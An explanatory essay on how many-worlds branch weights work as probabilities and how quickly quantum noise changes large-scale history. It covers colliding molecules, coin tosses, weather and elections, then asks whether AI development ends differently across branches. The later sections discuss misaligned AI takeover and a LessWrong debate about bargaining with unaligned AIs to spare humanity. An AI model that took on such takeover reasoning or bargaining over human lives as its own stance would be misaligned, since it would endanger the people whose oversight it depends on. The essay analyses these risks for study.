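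This can't happen when the branches have equal amplitudes. If the first cell is one of three equal branches, it has a third of the total weight, and any other equal division that includes it must also have three branches. A result that doesn't divide exactly into equal branches gets a range of probabilities. If 1,000 equal branches include 200 with a click and one that straddles the boundary between click and silence, the probability of a click lies between 0.200 and 0.201. Saunders proves that results which divide exactly get the Born rule's value. He also states, without setting out the proof, that the range for any other result always contains the Born rule's value.

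The weakness is that other quantities could pass the same test. Any quantity that adds up over cells, such as volume without the condition about amplitude, gives consistent frequencies at a single moment if one divides everything into equal amounts of it. There are stronger reasons for choosing amplitude, since the Schrödinger equation preserves its total and physicists already use it to describe branches. But the frequencies still follow from that choice.

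Saunders gives two reasons why credences should match these frequencies. First, it seems reasonable to give more weight to what happens more often when the person stands in the same physical relation to every branch. Second, the same credences follow from the Deutsch–Wallace axioms, which he concedes are "not entirely self-evident". Frequentism therefore gives believers in many-worlds something objective for probability statements to be about, but it doesn't replace the argument about rational decisions.

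### Why should frequencies count as evidence?

People believe quantum mechanics because its probabilities match the frequencies they observe. This is a problem for many-worlds, because on that view every sequence of results occurs in some branch.

Suppose a physicist runs a detector 100 times and hears 20 clicks. One hypothesis gives a click a weight of 0.2 and another gives it 0.5. If weights count as probabilities, the data favour the first hypothesis by about 235 million to one. Otherwise, both hypotheses imply only that some physicist hears 20 clicks, and the data favour neither.

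Comparing many-worlds with a collapse theory gives an equally strange result. If the collapse theory gives each run a 0.2 probability of a click, the probability of exactly 20 clicks in 100 runs is about 10%. If many-worlds assigned that result a probability of 1 because someone was certain to hear 20 clicks, hearing them would favor many-worlds over the collapse theory by a factor of ten. Any other number of clicks would favor it at least as strongly, so experiments could not test many-worlds.

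Greaves and Wayne Myrvold, in *Everett and Evidence* (2010), tried to solve both problems with principles of learning that apply whether an experiment has one outcome or many. Someone who follows these principles and treats repeated runs of an experiment as interchangeable should revise their beliefs about weights just as other people revise theirs about chances. Many-worlds then gets the same 10% credit for the 20 clicks as the collapse theory, so the frequencies don't favour either. Kent rejects this solution because his toy universes with useless weights suggest to him that numbers attached to branches don't become evidence just because somebody adopts a rule for learning from them.

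Another complaint is that some observers are certain to be misled. In a few branches, physicists who run the same detector hear about 50 clicks in 100 runs and conclude that the weight is 0.5. Saunders calls such people epistemically unlucky. A large enough single universe contains them too, just as a large enough population contains people who have been struck by lightning several times. Some critics want a guarantee, expressed without probabilities, that measurements reveal the weights. Saunders replies that no theory of probability offers one; a fair coin, for example, can land heads a thousand times in a row.

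That reply works if weights already measure how unlucky a person is. If they don't, the only difference between a misled physicist and a well-informed one is that they have seen different sequences. Solving the evidence problem therefore depends on whether at least one of the arguments for treating weights as probabilities is good enough.

### What depends on the answer

None of these arguments proves that a rational believer in many-worlds must treat weights as probabilities, because each relies on at least one assumption that an opponent can reject, such as branching indifference, separability or the choice of amplitude as the quantity to divide equally. But they all give the same numbers, and the alternatives that critics propose mostly conflict with experiments, with the rules of probability or with a person's own later choices. Believers in many-worlds therefore have good, though not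 conclusive, reason to plan by the weights.

If all of these arguments failed, however, the survival weight W would still be a physical quantity, but learning that W was 0.2 would give nobody a reason to be 20% confident of surviving, any more than the useless numbers in Kent's toy universe would. "Humanity survives in 20% of branches, by weight" would describe only the size of part of the quantum state. The observed frequencies would also no longer support many-worlds itself, so people would have less reason to think that the other branches exist.

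A credence about AI would not change. Someone who is 80% confident of a catastrophe bases that figure on how companies train their systems, how governments are likely to respond and how often people have controlled dangerous technologies. They can compare the figure with other people's, revise it when new evidence arrives and use it to decide what to work on. None of this requires branches, and their reasons would be the same if physicists proved that the wave function collapses.

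## How fast do quantum events change large-scale history?

A branch's weight matters to a forecast only if something different happens in that branch. An atom that decays inside a rock on the sea floor splits the quantum state, but people in both branches lead the same lives, at least for a while. A quantum event can affect whether humanity survives only after amplification, the growth of a microscopic difference into a large-scale one.

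A Geiger counter is built to amplify quantum events. It turns the decay of a single atom into an audible click, and anyone who lets the click decide whether they drive to work or take the train will have different mornings in different branches. It is harder to say how often, and how quickly, quantum events change large-scale history without such a device. People who think the wave function collapses face the same question, since for them the answer determines how much of the future is still open to chance.

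### Colliding balls

In *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, Albrecht and Phillips (2012) calculated how quickly collisions magnify quantum uncertainty in a gas of idealised billiard balls.

A ball can't have both an exact position and an exact momentum. If its position is uncertain by a width a, its sideways momentum is uncertain too, and the smaller a is, the further the ball may drift before it meets another one. For balls of mass m that travel at speed v and cover a distance l between collisions, the uncertainty in how far off centre two of them will hit is

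Δb = √2 × (a + ħl / 2amv)

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The first term in the brackets is the blur in position at the start, and the second is the drift. To avoid exaggerating the effect, Albrecht and Phillips chose the value of a that makes the sum as small as possible. For balls that weigh 160 grams and roll at one metre a second, with a metre between collisions, Δb is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, or a thirtieth of the width of a proton.

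Collisions then magnify the uncertainty. If a ball strikes another slightly further off centre, it rebounds at a slightly different angle, and the error grows until it reaches the next ball. Each collision multiplies the uncertainty by about 1 + 2l/r, where l is the distance between collisions and r is the ball's radius. For billiard balls with a radius of 2.9 centimetres that travel a metre between collisions, the factor is about 70. The uncertainty is about a nanometre after four collisions, six thousandths of a millimetre after six, and three centimetres after eight. It is then as large as the ball's radius, and quantum mechanics no longer determines which ball it will hit next.

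| System | Distance between collisions | Uncertainty at the start | Growth per collision | Collisions until quantum uncertainty dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper cars | 2 m | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ m | 5 times | 25 |
| Billiard balls | 1 m | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ m | 70 times | 8 |
| Water molecules at body temperature | 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ m | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ m | 4.6 times | 0.6 |
| Air molecules | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ m | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ m | about 4,250 times | −0.3 |

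The formula breaks down for air, giving a negative number, because an air molecule's uncertainty is already 18 times its radius before its first collision and needs no amplification. Air molecules collide about once every nanosecond, so branches would almost immediately differ in which molecules hit which.

The results for large objects are less useful than they look, because friction stops real billiard balls, few shots contain eight such collisions in a row, and people steer bumper cars. Still, large errors in the initial uncertainty change the estimate little, because the uncertainty grows exponentially. If it started a million times smaller, the billiard balls would need only about three more collisions. The result for air is more reliable because it needs no amplification, but it isn't entirely new. In a 2022 note on UC Davis' *Origin of Probabilities*, Albrecht acknowledged that physicists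 had been tracing the statistics of heat to quantum mechanics since 1959.

### A coin toss

Albrecht and Phillips went well beyond gases, claiming that every successful practical use of probability has a quantum origin, including bets on the digits of pi. Their main example was an ordinary coin toss. On the usual view, as Physics World summarised it, a 50% chance of heads reflects ignorance, and someone who knew the forces on the coin precisely enough could predict how it would land.

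Their calculation starts with the timing of nerve signals, which varies by about a millisecond. One proposed cause is the random opening and closing of ion channels, the protein pores through which nerve cells pass electric charge. Water molecules jostle these proteins, and the calculation for water suggests that this jostling is quantum in origin.

Suppose a hand rising at 5 metres a second flicks a coin upwards, adding another 5 metres a second. If the flick comes a millisecond late, the flight time changes by half a millisecond. A similar error in the catch raises the total uncertainty to about 0.7 milliseconds. Albrecht and Phillips assumed the coin was a centimetre across and calculated its spin as 4v/πd, where v is the speed the flick adds and d is the diameter. That gives about 640 turns a second. In 0.7 milliseconds the coin makes nearly half a turn, enough to swap heads and tails.

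These inputs don't describe a normal toss. A coin launched at 10 metres a second rises about five metres and stays in the air for two seconds. According to Gizmodo's *Turns Out Coin Tosses Are Much Less Random Than You Thought*, the statistician Persi Diaconis found that a typical flip lasts half a second, which corresponds to a launch speed of about 2.5 metres a second.

The spin rate is further off. Chandra (2020), in *Can One Hear the Fate of a Coin?*, recorded about 200 tosses of a US quarter on a phone and calculated how fast the coin was spinning from the rise and fall of its ringing. Assuming two pulses of sound per turn, he got 55 turns a second, give or take 10. He also cites 36 to 40 turns a second from earlier measurements with half-dollars by Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery.

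At 55 turns a second instead of 640, the timing uncertainty equals about 0.04 of a turn, or 14 degrees. A coin is edge-on once every half turn, so it will be within 14 degrees of edge-on in about one toss in six. In the other five, neural timing noise of this size would usually leave the result unchanged.

The conclusion could still be right for a different reason. *Probability, physics, and the coin toss* (Mahadevan and Yong, 2011) describes the mathematician Joseph Keller's analysis of a coin that turns end over end and lands without bouncing. The result depends on the launch speed and the spin. When one is plotted against the other, heads and tails form alternating bands that get narrower as the toss gets more vigorous. At 55 turns a second, a coin turns about 27 times in a half-second flight, so a 2% change in either quantity adds or removes about half a turn. Noise in how hard the thumb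 pushes might easily cause a change that large.

Chandra's own spin rates varied by nearly 20% from toss to toss, but the branches of a single toss may vary less. Some of the variation between tosses will come from the grip or the position of the thumb, which may be the same in nearly every branch by the time the person starts to flick. Nobody seems to have measured how much the spin rate can still vary at that point.

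How a coin lands depends almost entirely on how it is flipped. Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004) reported that Harvard engineers built Diaconis a mechanical flipper, and that a coin it launched in exactly the same way each time also landed the same way. With such a machine, nearly all the branch weight would presumably go to one result.

Large numbers of human tosses can't settle the question either. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) reports 350,757 flips by 48 people, of which 50.8% landed on the side that had faced up at the start. Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery had predicted about 51%, because a tossed coin usually wobbles as well as turning over. Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) explains their model with an imaginary arrow sticking out of the coin's face.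 The wobble makes the arrow trace an off-centre circle, so it spends slightly more time pointing towards the side it began on. If the coin's axis of spin is 10 degrees away from that of a perfect end-over-end flip, the coin has a 51% chance of landing on the side it started on.

The bias varied between people, from 48.7% to 60.1%, and faded with practice. It shows that the starting position slightly affects the result. The frequencies would be the same if people's launches differed for purely classical reasons, so they are not evidence that the remaining 49% or so comes from quantum events.

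### The weather

Weather is the best-studied amplifier of small differences. In the 1963 model of chaos by MIT meteorologist Edward Lorenz, small errors grow, but a forecaster can always see further ahead by starting with smaller ones. According to *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer 2024), the butterfly effect originally referred to a more drastic proposal Lorenz made in 1969, that in some fluids with many scales of motion, two nearly identical states become as different as two randomly chosen ones within a finite time, however small the initial difference.

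Weather forecasts may have a finite limit because errors grow faster at small scales. Consider a model that divides the atmosphere into boxes 10 kilometres wide and can forecast seven days ahead. Halving the width of the boxes reduces the initial error, but errors in the newly visible small eddies grow twice as fast, so this adds only three and a half days to the forecast. Halving it again adds a day and three quarters. Even after infinitely many halvings, the total is 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), or 14 days. Palmer, a physicist at Oxford, says that the average limit for day-to-day weather may be around two weeks, though the atmosphere is sometimes easier to predict and sometimes harder. Nobody has proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, have such a limit.

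Simulations support the estimate. Falko Judt of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research ran a detailed global weather model twice for 20 days, with starting temperatures that differed by about a thousandth of a degree. The two runs stayed close for six days, then thunderstorms and other small disturbances began to drive them apart. After 17 days they were no more alike than the climate alone would make them. *Confronting the unpredictable* (Hosansky, 2019) reports Judt's conclusion that daily weather can never be forecast more than two or three weeks ahead.

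Tobias Selz and George Craig reduced the usual initial errors by a factor of 1,000, but differences in the small eddies still grew rapidly in physics-based models. An AI forecasting system showed no such growth. Palmer attributes this to its training data, because the observations are already as uncertain as they can be at the smallest scales and so don't capture the effect. The smoothness of AI forecasts therefore doesn't show that the real atmosphere is insensitive to small changes.

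A thousandth of a degree is still an enormous difference compared with the motion of single molecules. In *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024) asked whether the random jostling of molecules (thermal noise) could make turbulent air unpredictable. They couldn't simulate the full equations, because simulations on the best computers reach a Reynolds number (a measure of how turbulent a flow is) of around 500, and the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere has one of about 200 million. Instead they used a shell model, which represents the motion at each scale by a single number, with each scale half the size of the one above.

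The model's many runs all began from the same state, but each had different, extremely weak random noise. The noise disturbed the smallest eddies, which disturbed the next size up, and so on to the largest. At the scale examined most closely, the runs differed by 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as the noise could have caused directly. Changing how the noise depended on scale did not change the final statistics.

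The time this takes depends on the size of the eddy. For eddies larger than about 10 centimetres, it is

t = 3.4 × ℓ^(2/3) / ε^(1/3)

where ℓ is the size of the eddy and ε is the rate at which turbulence turns energy into heat. With the value of ε that Bandak and colleagues used for air near the ground (0.04 in metric units), an eddy the size of a coffee mug becomes unpredictable in about two seconds, one 100 metres across in under four minutes, and one a kilometre across in about 17 minutes. They caution that their results rest on a shell model and that others still need to check whether real fluids behave in the same way. The formula also doesn't extend to weather systems hundreds of kilometres wide, which are not this kind of turbulence.

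### From simulated noise to quantum noise

None of these simulations includes quantum mechanics. Judt changed the temperature, and Bandak and colleagues added random pushes to represent molecules. If molecules moved like classical billiard balls, their positions and velocities at the branch point would determine their later jostling, even though we wouldn't know what it was. Every branch would then have the same thermal noise and, a month later, the same weather.

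The argument that weather differs between branches depends on Albrecht and Phillips's calculation for air. If, within about a nanosecond, quantum uncertainty decides which molecules collide, each branch soon has its own thermal noise. That noise randomises small eddies within seconds and kilometre-sized ones within an hour. These disturbances then affect thunderstorms and eventually whole weather systems. Each step has some support from theory or simulation, but nobody has simulated the whole sequence, and the step from quantum uncertainty to thermal noise comes from a simple model of colliding balls.

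The size of the quantum noise probably matters little. Bandak and colleagues estimated roughly how weak noise would have to be before it failed to make the large eddies random. For a Reynolds number of 200 million, their estimate is a decimal with thousands of zeros after the point. So even if Albrecht and Phillips greatly overstated the quantum part of thermal noise, what remained would very likely still make the large eddies random, and would take only slightly longer to do so.

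If many-worlds is correct, then three weeks after a branch point, nearly all the weight probably belongs to branches whose daily weather is unrelated to that of any one branch chosen in advance. The branches would still share a climate. Chicago would be cold in January in nearly all of them, but it would snow on different days.

### Who is born and who dies

Conception may be even more sensitive than weather. A man usually ejaculates tens of millions of sperm, each with a different selection of his genes, and at most a few reach the egg. The surrounding fluid keeps jostling them, so a slight change in timing or position could let a different one arrive first. Nautilus' *Why Every Coin Flip May Be a Schrödinger's Cat* quotes the philosopher David Papineau, who thinks it "very likely" that a child's sex is a matter of quantum chance. No experiment has traced a conception back to a quantum event.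 But with so many near-identical competitors, it is hard to see how the same sperm could win in every branch, particularly once different weather has changed when the parents got home.

Recombination is another source of variation. When the body makes sperm and eggs, enzymes cut paired chromosomes and rejoin them in new combinations. In men this happens weeks before conception, and in women before they are born. A branch point on the day of conception therefore comes too late to change either parent's recombinations, though a different sperm may still fertilize the egg. A branch point a year earlier can also change the father's recombinations.

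So almost everyone conceived more than a few weeks after a branch point is likely to be a different person in different branches. This changes history a great deal, but slowly. The first of these children are born about ten months after the branch point, and decades pass before any of them runs a company or a country. A participant in a LessWrong discussion recalled a remark by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that Hitler, Stalin and Mao each had a one-in-two chance of being born a girl, so the chance that all three were boys was one in eight. If any of them had been a girl, the twentieth century would have gone very differently.

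Deaths can change history sooner, because they affect people who already have power. Many road accidents depend on differences of a second or a metre, and branches will soon differ by that much. An infection can depend on whether a few virus particles reach a cell, and a cancer can start with a change to a single molecule of DNA. But many people die of diseases that have been developing for years, and they may die at about the same time in most branches.

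According to Canadian figures cited in the same discussion, the yearly death rate is about 0.1% at age 35, 0.5% at 55 and 3% at 75, or roughly 0.4%, 2% and 12% over four years. Nobody knows what share of these deaths depends on quantum events during the four years.

| What comes to differ between branches | Rough time after the branch point | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which air molecules collide | A nanosecond | Fairly strong: Albrecht and Phillips used a simple model, but the effect is large and needs no amplification |
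| Which billiard ball hits which | About 8 seconds, without friction | Moderate: a calculation for ideal balls |
| How a tossed coin lands | Unknown; perhaps within a second if the quantum noise in the thumb is large enough | Weak: realistic spin rates undermine the published calculation |
| Gusts of wind up to a kilometre across | Seconds to about 17 minutes | Moderate: a shell model with thermal noise; the quantum step is an inference |
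| Daily weather around the world | Two to three weeks | Strong for the growth of small errors; the quantum step is an inference |
| Which children are conceived | Weeks at most | Plausible, but without direct evidence |
| Who dies in accidents | Days to weeks | Plausible; nobody has estimated the share |
| Who dies of illness | Months to decades | Weak: many illnesses may be well under way already |

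These times mark when details begin to differ, which is much easier to estimate than when the differences become large enough for historians to notice.

### The 2028 election

In 2024, Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued on the site about how predictable the 2028 US presidential election was. They imagined an observer who knows everything about the present except how future quantum events will turn out, and disagreed about whether this observer could be more than 99.9% sure who would win. In terms of branches, the question is whether the results other than the most likely one have a total weight of more than 0.1%.

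Kwa thought chaotic systems would quickly amplify quantum randomness and change many facts about the world by election day. Habryka expected some large-scale patterns to persist despite this randomness. People can see only the obvious ones, such as economic trends and polls, but he thought there are probably many more. He thought an observer who could see them all would be well over 99.9% sure of the election result.

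One person who sided with Kwa looked for a real election that the weather could have decided. George W. Bush won the presidency in 2000 by carrying Florida, where his official margin was 537 votes. In Okaloosa County, he received 52,186 votes to Al Gore's 16,989. Research on earlier elections had found that an inch of rain above normal reduces turnout by about 0.9%. At that rate, two inches in Okaloosa would have reduced Bush's total by about 939 votes and Gore's by about 306, a net gain for Gore of about 634, enough to make Gore president. Election day was dry, but rainfall records from nearby Pensacola for the first two weeks of November over ten years included one day in 140 with more than two inches.

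The estimate assumes that rain keeps the same proportion of each candidate's supporters at home. If it put off Gore's voters more than Bush's, the same storm could have increased Bush's lead. The total probability also depends on how often an election is close enough for rain to decide it. Besides 2000, the commenter named one such election, in 1976, when Jimmy Carter won Ohio and Wisconsin narrowly. Two elections out of 59 is about 3%, and 3% of one in 140 is about 0.02%. Four or five separate storm tracks, each as likely and as decisive as the one over Okaloosa, would bring the total to 0.1%. The commenter thought that there were several in Florida alone, so the probability from election-day weather might reach Kwa's threshold, but it wouldn't be "well over" it, as the commenter claimed.

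Someone could also create the uncertainty on purpose. Another participant, who used to make everyday decisions with a quantum random number generator, imagined a donor who uses one to choose a risky investment for $1 million that pays 1,000 to 1. In one outcome in a thousand, the donor ends up with $1 billion and gives it all to a candidate. If that raised the candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 100%, the donor would add 0.05% of quantum uncertainty to the election. The participant made up these numbers, and I doubt very much that any donation could guarantee victory, but the example shows how little it takes to come close to 0.1%.

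The main counter-argument was that small effects cancel. If thousands of people consulted quantum random number generators before they voted, individual votes would differ between branches, but the totals would be almost the same. A critic compared voters' opinions to the plans for a house. If someone nudges a plank in the pile, the builders still put it, or one like it, in the right place. Political opinions rest on years of experience and don't change easily even when people meet new evidence, so a little noise in the brain shouldn't affect them. Employment and petrol prices also depend on large trends that would be much the same if history started again.

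This is a good argument about voters who act independently. Suppose each of the six million people who voted in Florida in 2000 had a 1% chance of switching sides because of quantum noise in the brain, which is surely far too high. If switches in the two directions were equally common, they would typically change the margin by only about 500 votes. That might have mattered in 2000, but it would rarely matter in other elections.

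But a single event that affects millions of people, such as a storm, a candidate's illness or an assassination, can push many voters the same way, and those effects don't cancel. In July 2024 a gunman fired at Donald Trump from about 137 metres away at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, and grazed his ear. The wind was 2 to 3 metres a second. By one participant's figure for wind drift, a crosswind of that strength would have moved the bullet about an inch. By the shell-model estimate, gusts 100 metres across differ between branches within minutes, so the wind when he fired may well have varied even between branches that separated earlier that afternoon.

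Ordinary mortality alone could be enough to reach 0.1%. If a likely winner is about 70 and has an 8% chance of dying within four years, only one such death in 80 would have to both depend on quantum events and change the result. Habryka would have to show that this share is smaller, and also rule out storms and gunmen. Kwa is therefore probably right. One participant guessed that the quantum uncertainty was between 1% and 10%.

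But 0.1% is a low threshold, and an election can meet it without being anything like a quantum coin. A forecaster who gives a party a 45% chance four years in advance also doesn't know many things that may be largely settled already, such as the effects of laws Congress has passed and the opinions of people who rarely talk to pollsters. The branches in which that party wins could have a total weight of 45%, but they could also have a weight of 3% or 97%.

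## Would the outcome of AI development differ between branches?

If the 2028 election can come out differently in different branches, perhaps the outcome of AI development can too. It almost certainly does differ in a weak sense, since nearly every possible history has some weight, however tiny. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention*, discusses deliberately adding randomness so that humanity survives in some branch. It concludes that this is "astronomically unlikely" to make the difference between humanity surviving in some branches and in none, because there are so many branches already. A forecaster, though, wants to know how much weight each outcome has.

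### Randomness in training

A neural network starts as a large set of random numbers, its parameters, which a training program adjusts step by step. The program also shuffles the training data into a random order. It gets its random numbers from a formula that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. If an engineer sets the seed to 42, it is 42 in every branch that splits off afterward. If the program takes its seed from the computer's clock or small irregularities in the hardware, the seed may differ between branches.

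Training can vary even with a fixed seed. Computer chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In a common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0, because the format can't store 100,000,001, but 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 comes to 1. Processors working in parallel may add their results in whatever order they finish, which depends on tiny differences in timing.

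Even rounding errors can change the network that training produces. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained many copies of some fairly small networks, varying one source of randomness at a time. The trained copies differed from one another by about the same amount whether the source was the starting parameters, the order of the data or the chips' rounding. Changing a single bit in the starting parameters had roughly the same effect as choosing a new random seed. As with the weather, a tiny difference at the start grows until the final parameters are quite different.

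A training run that begins more than a few days after a branch point will probably produce different parameters in almost every branch, but the networks may still behave alike. Keller Jordan's *Calibrated Chaos* (2023) traced most of the variation between runs to sensitivity to initial conditions, but found that standard image classifiers from different runs are almost equally accurate on new images of the same kind.

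Differences can be larger on unfamiliar problems. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of Google's language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the random choices. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test questions. But on questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", their scores ranged from 0% to 66%.

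The goals of a powerful AI system could follow either pattern. If systems acquire goals as uniformly as image classifiers acquire accuracy, all runs of a given method will succeed or fail together. If goals vary between runs, as BERT's handling of who visited whom did, one run may produce a system that behaves well in situations its makers never tested, and the next may not. Nobody has repeatedly trained a system far more capable than people and compared the results. Developers could reduce the variation by discarding runs that fail safety tests, but this would only remove faults that the tests detect.

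### Randomness in use

Trained models also give varying answers to the same request. Horace He, of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). He sent a large language model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, using the setting that makes the model always choose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City.

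He blamed the way servers process requests in batches. The size of a batch affects the rounding, and it depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. When He changed the software so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Traffic on a popular service depends on what thousands of people are doing at a given second, so it will differ between branches soon after they separate. It matters little if a model words an answer about someone's birthplace differently. But an AI agent that works for hours builds each step on the previous one, so if it phrases one search differently, it may find another document and write different code. Most of the time it will probably still finish the same task.

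### People and politics

Powerful AI also depends on decisions by a small number of people. Suppose ten people matter most, and each has a 0.3% chance of dying in a given year, a typical figure for people in their forties. The chance that at least one dies within five years is then about 14%. Some of these deaths, like some election results, will differ between branches.

Matolcsi, in the discussion of *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), suggested a longer chain of events. A nuclear attack on Taiwan halts the development of advanced chips. Meanwhile, the president of El Salvador hears a good pitch for designer babies and legalises the experiments, which work. Presumably some of the children grow up to be better at alignment research than anyone alive today. The story is far-fetched, but there are a great many others like it, and the weights of all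 those that end in survival add up.

It is harder to say how much any single person changes the result. In November 2023 four members of OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. If one of the four had changed their mind, the dismissal might not have happened, so it is a good candidate for something that differed between branches. But Altman was back within five days, after nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave, and a year later it would have been hard to tell from OpenAI's products that he had been away.

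### Why the outcome might be the same anyway

An outcome is overdetermined if it occurs in branches carrying nearly all the weight, whatever small events happen. Competition is one reason to expect the outcome of AI development to be overdetermined. If the head of a laboratory dies, the successor faces the same rivals and investors, and if the laboratory closes, its staff find jobs at others. Progress in AI also comes from thousands of researchers, whose good and bad days largely cancel out, much as quantum noise in millions of voters' brains would.

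The difficulty of alignment may also be the same in every branch, like a digit of pi, at least if all runs of a training method behave alike. If none of the methods that people can find in time works, humanity fails in every branch that relies on them.

Many different paths may also end in the same catastrophe. Discussing AI systems with random goals, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, said that perhaps humanity survives in 1% of its branches, AIs make paperclips in another 1%, giant gold obelisks in another 1%, and so on. In this picture, the randomness of training determines what the AI builds, and people die whatever it builds.

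None of these considerations is conclusive. Competition matters much less if governments agree on limits, and governments can change. Even if the difficulty is fixed, people may overcome it with ten more years, and the number of years available can vary between branches. Many paths lead to catastrophe only if nobody can recover from the first serious failure. If alignment turns out to be easy, humanity may survive in nearly all branches by weight, whoever runs the laboratories.

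Soares wrote that a 20% chance that "we make it" is not the same as 20% of branches making it, and he guessed that the result was "grossly overdetermined" one way or the other.

### Paying for lives in other branches

Soares was replying to people who hoped that humans in branches where humanity survives could trade with misaligned AIs in other branches to get them to spare human lives. Branches can't communicate, so this would be an acausal trade, in which each party predicts what the other would do and acts on the prediction.

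In the version of the plan in Matolcsi's post, people in branches where alignment succeeds use their future wealth to simulate many societies that are about to build powerful AI. If an unaligned AI takes over a simulated society but leaves its people to live freely on Earth, the simulators reward it with ten planets in the real universe. An AI that takes over a real society can't tell whether it is in a simulation. It spares the Earth because a good chance of getting ten planets is worth more to it than keeping one.

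Several commenters, including Soares and Oliver Habryka, thought the argument didn't need the simulations, because an AI that cares about the real universe has no reason to care how many simulated copies of it there are. It only needs to know how much matter it will gain in surviving branches if it gives up some here, and how much weight those branches have.

Suppose that the AI values matter in proportion to its quantity and counts each branch by its weight. Let W be the survival weight, c the share of its universe that the AI gives up by sparing people, and f the share of theirs that the survivors pay. The AI gains from the trade if

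f × W > c × (1 − W)

If W is 0.2 and sparing humanity means giving up one planet, the survivors have to give more than four planets in return. If W is 0.01, they have to give more than 99. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, reached a similar conclusion from ordinary bargaining. He argued that if humanity has a small chance p of winning, it can expect a share of roughly that size, but he didn't know whether that would be enough for an hour, a year or a billion years.

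### Where 2^-75 comes from

Soares wrote that if humanity is "75 even-odds quantum coincidences away from victory", the survivors could hardly get a single star for the losers even if they traded all their matter. The branches where 75 quantum coins all come up heads have a total weight of 2^-75, or about 1 in 4 × 10²². If the survivors' universe has about 4 × 10²² stars, they would have to trade all of them for one star in the doomed branches.

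Matolcsi and others at first read 2^-75 as Soares's estimate of W. Soares explained that it was the weight below which survivors have too little to trade for a star, and that he hadn't derived it by estimating how close humanity was to success.

The threshold is roughly right. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach, about one in five billion of those a civilisation from Earth could get to. That implies about 15 billion reachable galaxies. With 100 billion stars each, they would contain 1.5 × 10²¹ stars, which would put the threshold near 2^-70.

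Sparing people may require an AI to give up more than one star, however. It might have to build its first factories more slowly or on another planet, which would delay its expansion. Matolcsi estimated that if alien civilisations are also expanding, a year's delay could lose the AI up to one part in 100 million of the reachable universe.

| What sparing people costs the AI | Share of its universe | Smallest W, if survivors pay everything | Smallest W, if survivors pay 1% |
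|---|---|---|---|
| One star | 1 in 4 × 10²² | 3 × 10⁻²³ (2^-75) | 3 × 10⁻²¹ |
| A year's delay, without aliens | 1 in 5 billion | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| A year's delay, with aliens | 1 in 100 million | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ |

Matolcsi replied that the delay might matter little to the AI, because a careful AI would want to think for a while before sending out probes it might lose control of. If the AI does care about losing a year, though, W has to be trillions of times larger than 2^-75 for survivors to compensate it. He granted that the trade would already be difficult at a weight of one in a billion.

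### Would so small a weight make safety work pointless?

Matolcsi then asked why Soares worked on AI safety at all if he thought W might be below 2^-75. Soares answered that someone in a fully deterministic universe who didn't know whether it would survive wouldn't give up on it just because the outcome was already fixed.

That is a good reply to fatalism, but Matolcsi made a different argument. Quantum events affect who is conceived, so Soares was born in only some of the branches that separated fifty years ago. If survival has a total weight of at most 2^-75 across all of them, the chance of survival can't be much higher in the branches that contain Soares, so his life's work can't have made much difference. By this argument, he would save more lives by buying bed nets against malaria.

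The arithmetic holds up fairly well. If Soares exists in half of the branches by weight, humanity's chance of survival in those branches is at most 2^-74. If only one conception in 50 million would have produced him, the limit rises to about 2^-49, or two in a quadrillion. For eight billion people, that amounts to about 0.00001 of a life.

Matolcsi made a similar argument about a single year. Each year, he thought, someone of Soares's importance has at least a 0.1% chance of dying, falling seriously ill or losing their career to a scandal, and smaller misfortunes cost people weeks of work. So in the luckiest tenth of branches a year from now, people will have done perhaps a hundredth of a year more of such work than in a typical branch. If W is below 2^-75, it can be at most about ten times larger in that luckiest tenth, or 2^-72. An extra hundredth of a year's work is therefore worth at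 most 2^-72, and a full year at most about 2^-65. (Matolcsi wrote 2^-62, which is a looser limit.)

He added that such a figure could still justify the work if one counts the enormous number of possible future people, but that at 2^-100 he would choose fighting malaria instead. Both figures are far too small to justify the work for someone who counts only people alive now.

### Greenblatt's calculation

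Ryan Greenblatt argued in the other direction, using the value of Soares's work to derive a lower limit on W. He supposed that Soares thinks the risk of an AI takeover would be at least one in 10 billion higher if he had never been born, since someone who put the figure far lower might choose different work. Guessing that Soares was 35, Greenblatt assumed that about one quantum coin toss 35 years earlier decided whether Soares, or someone equally useful, was born. On these assumptions, one toss can reduce the risk by one in 10 billion, or about 2^-33, and 75 tosses should be able to reduce it far more.

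One toss is a generous figure. Even if we require that Soares himself exist and allow another 25 tosses for his conception, the weight is about 2^-59, or 65,000 times the threshold.

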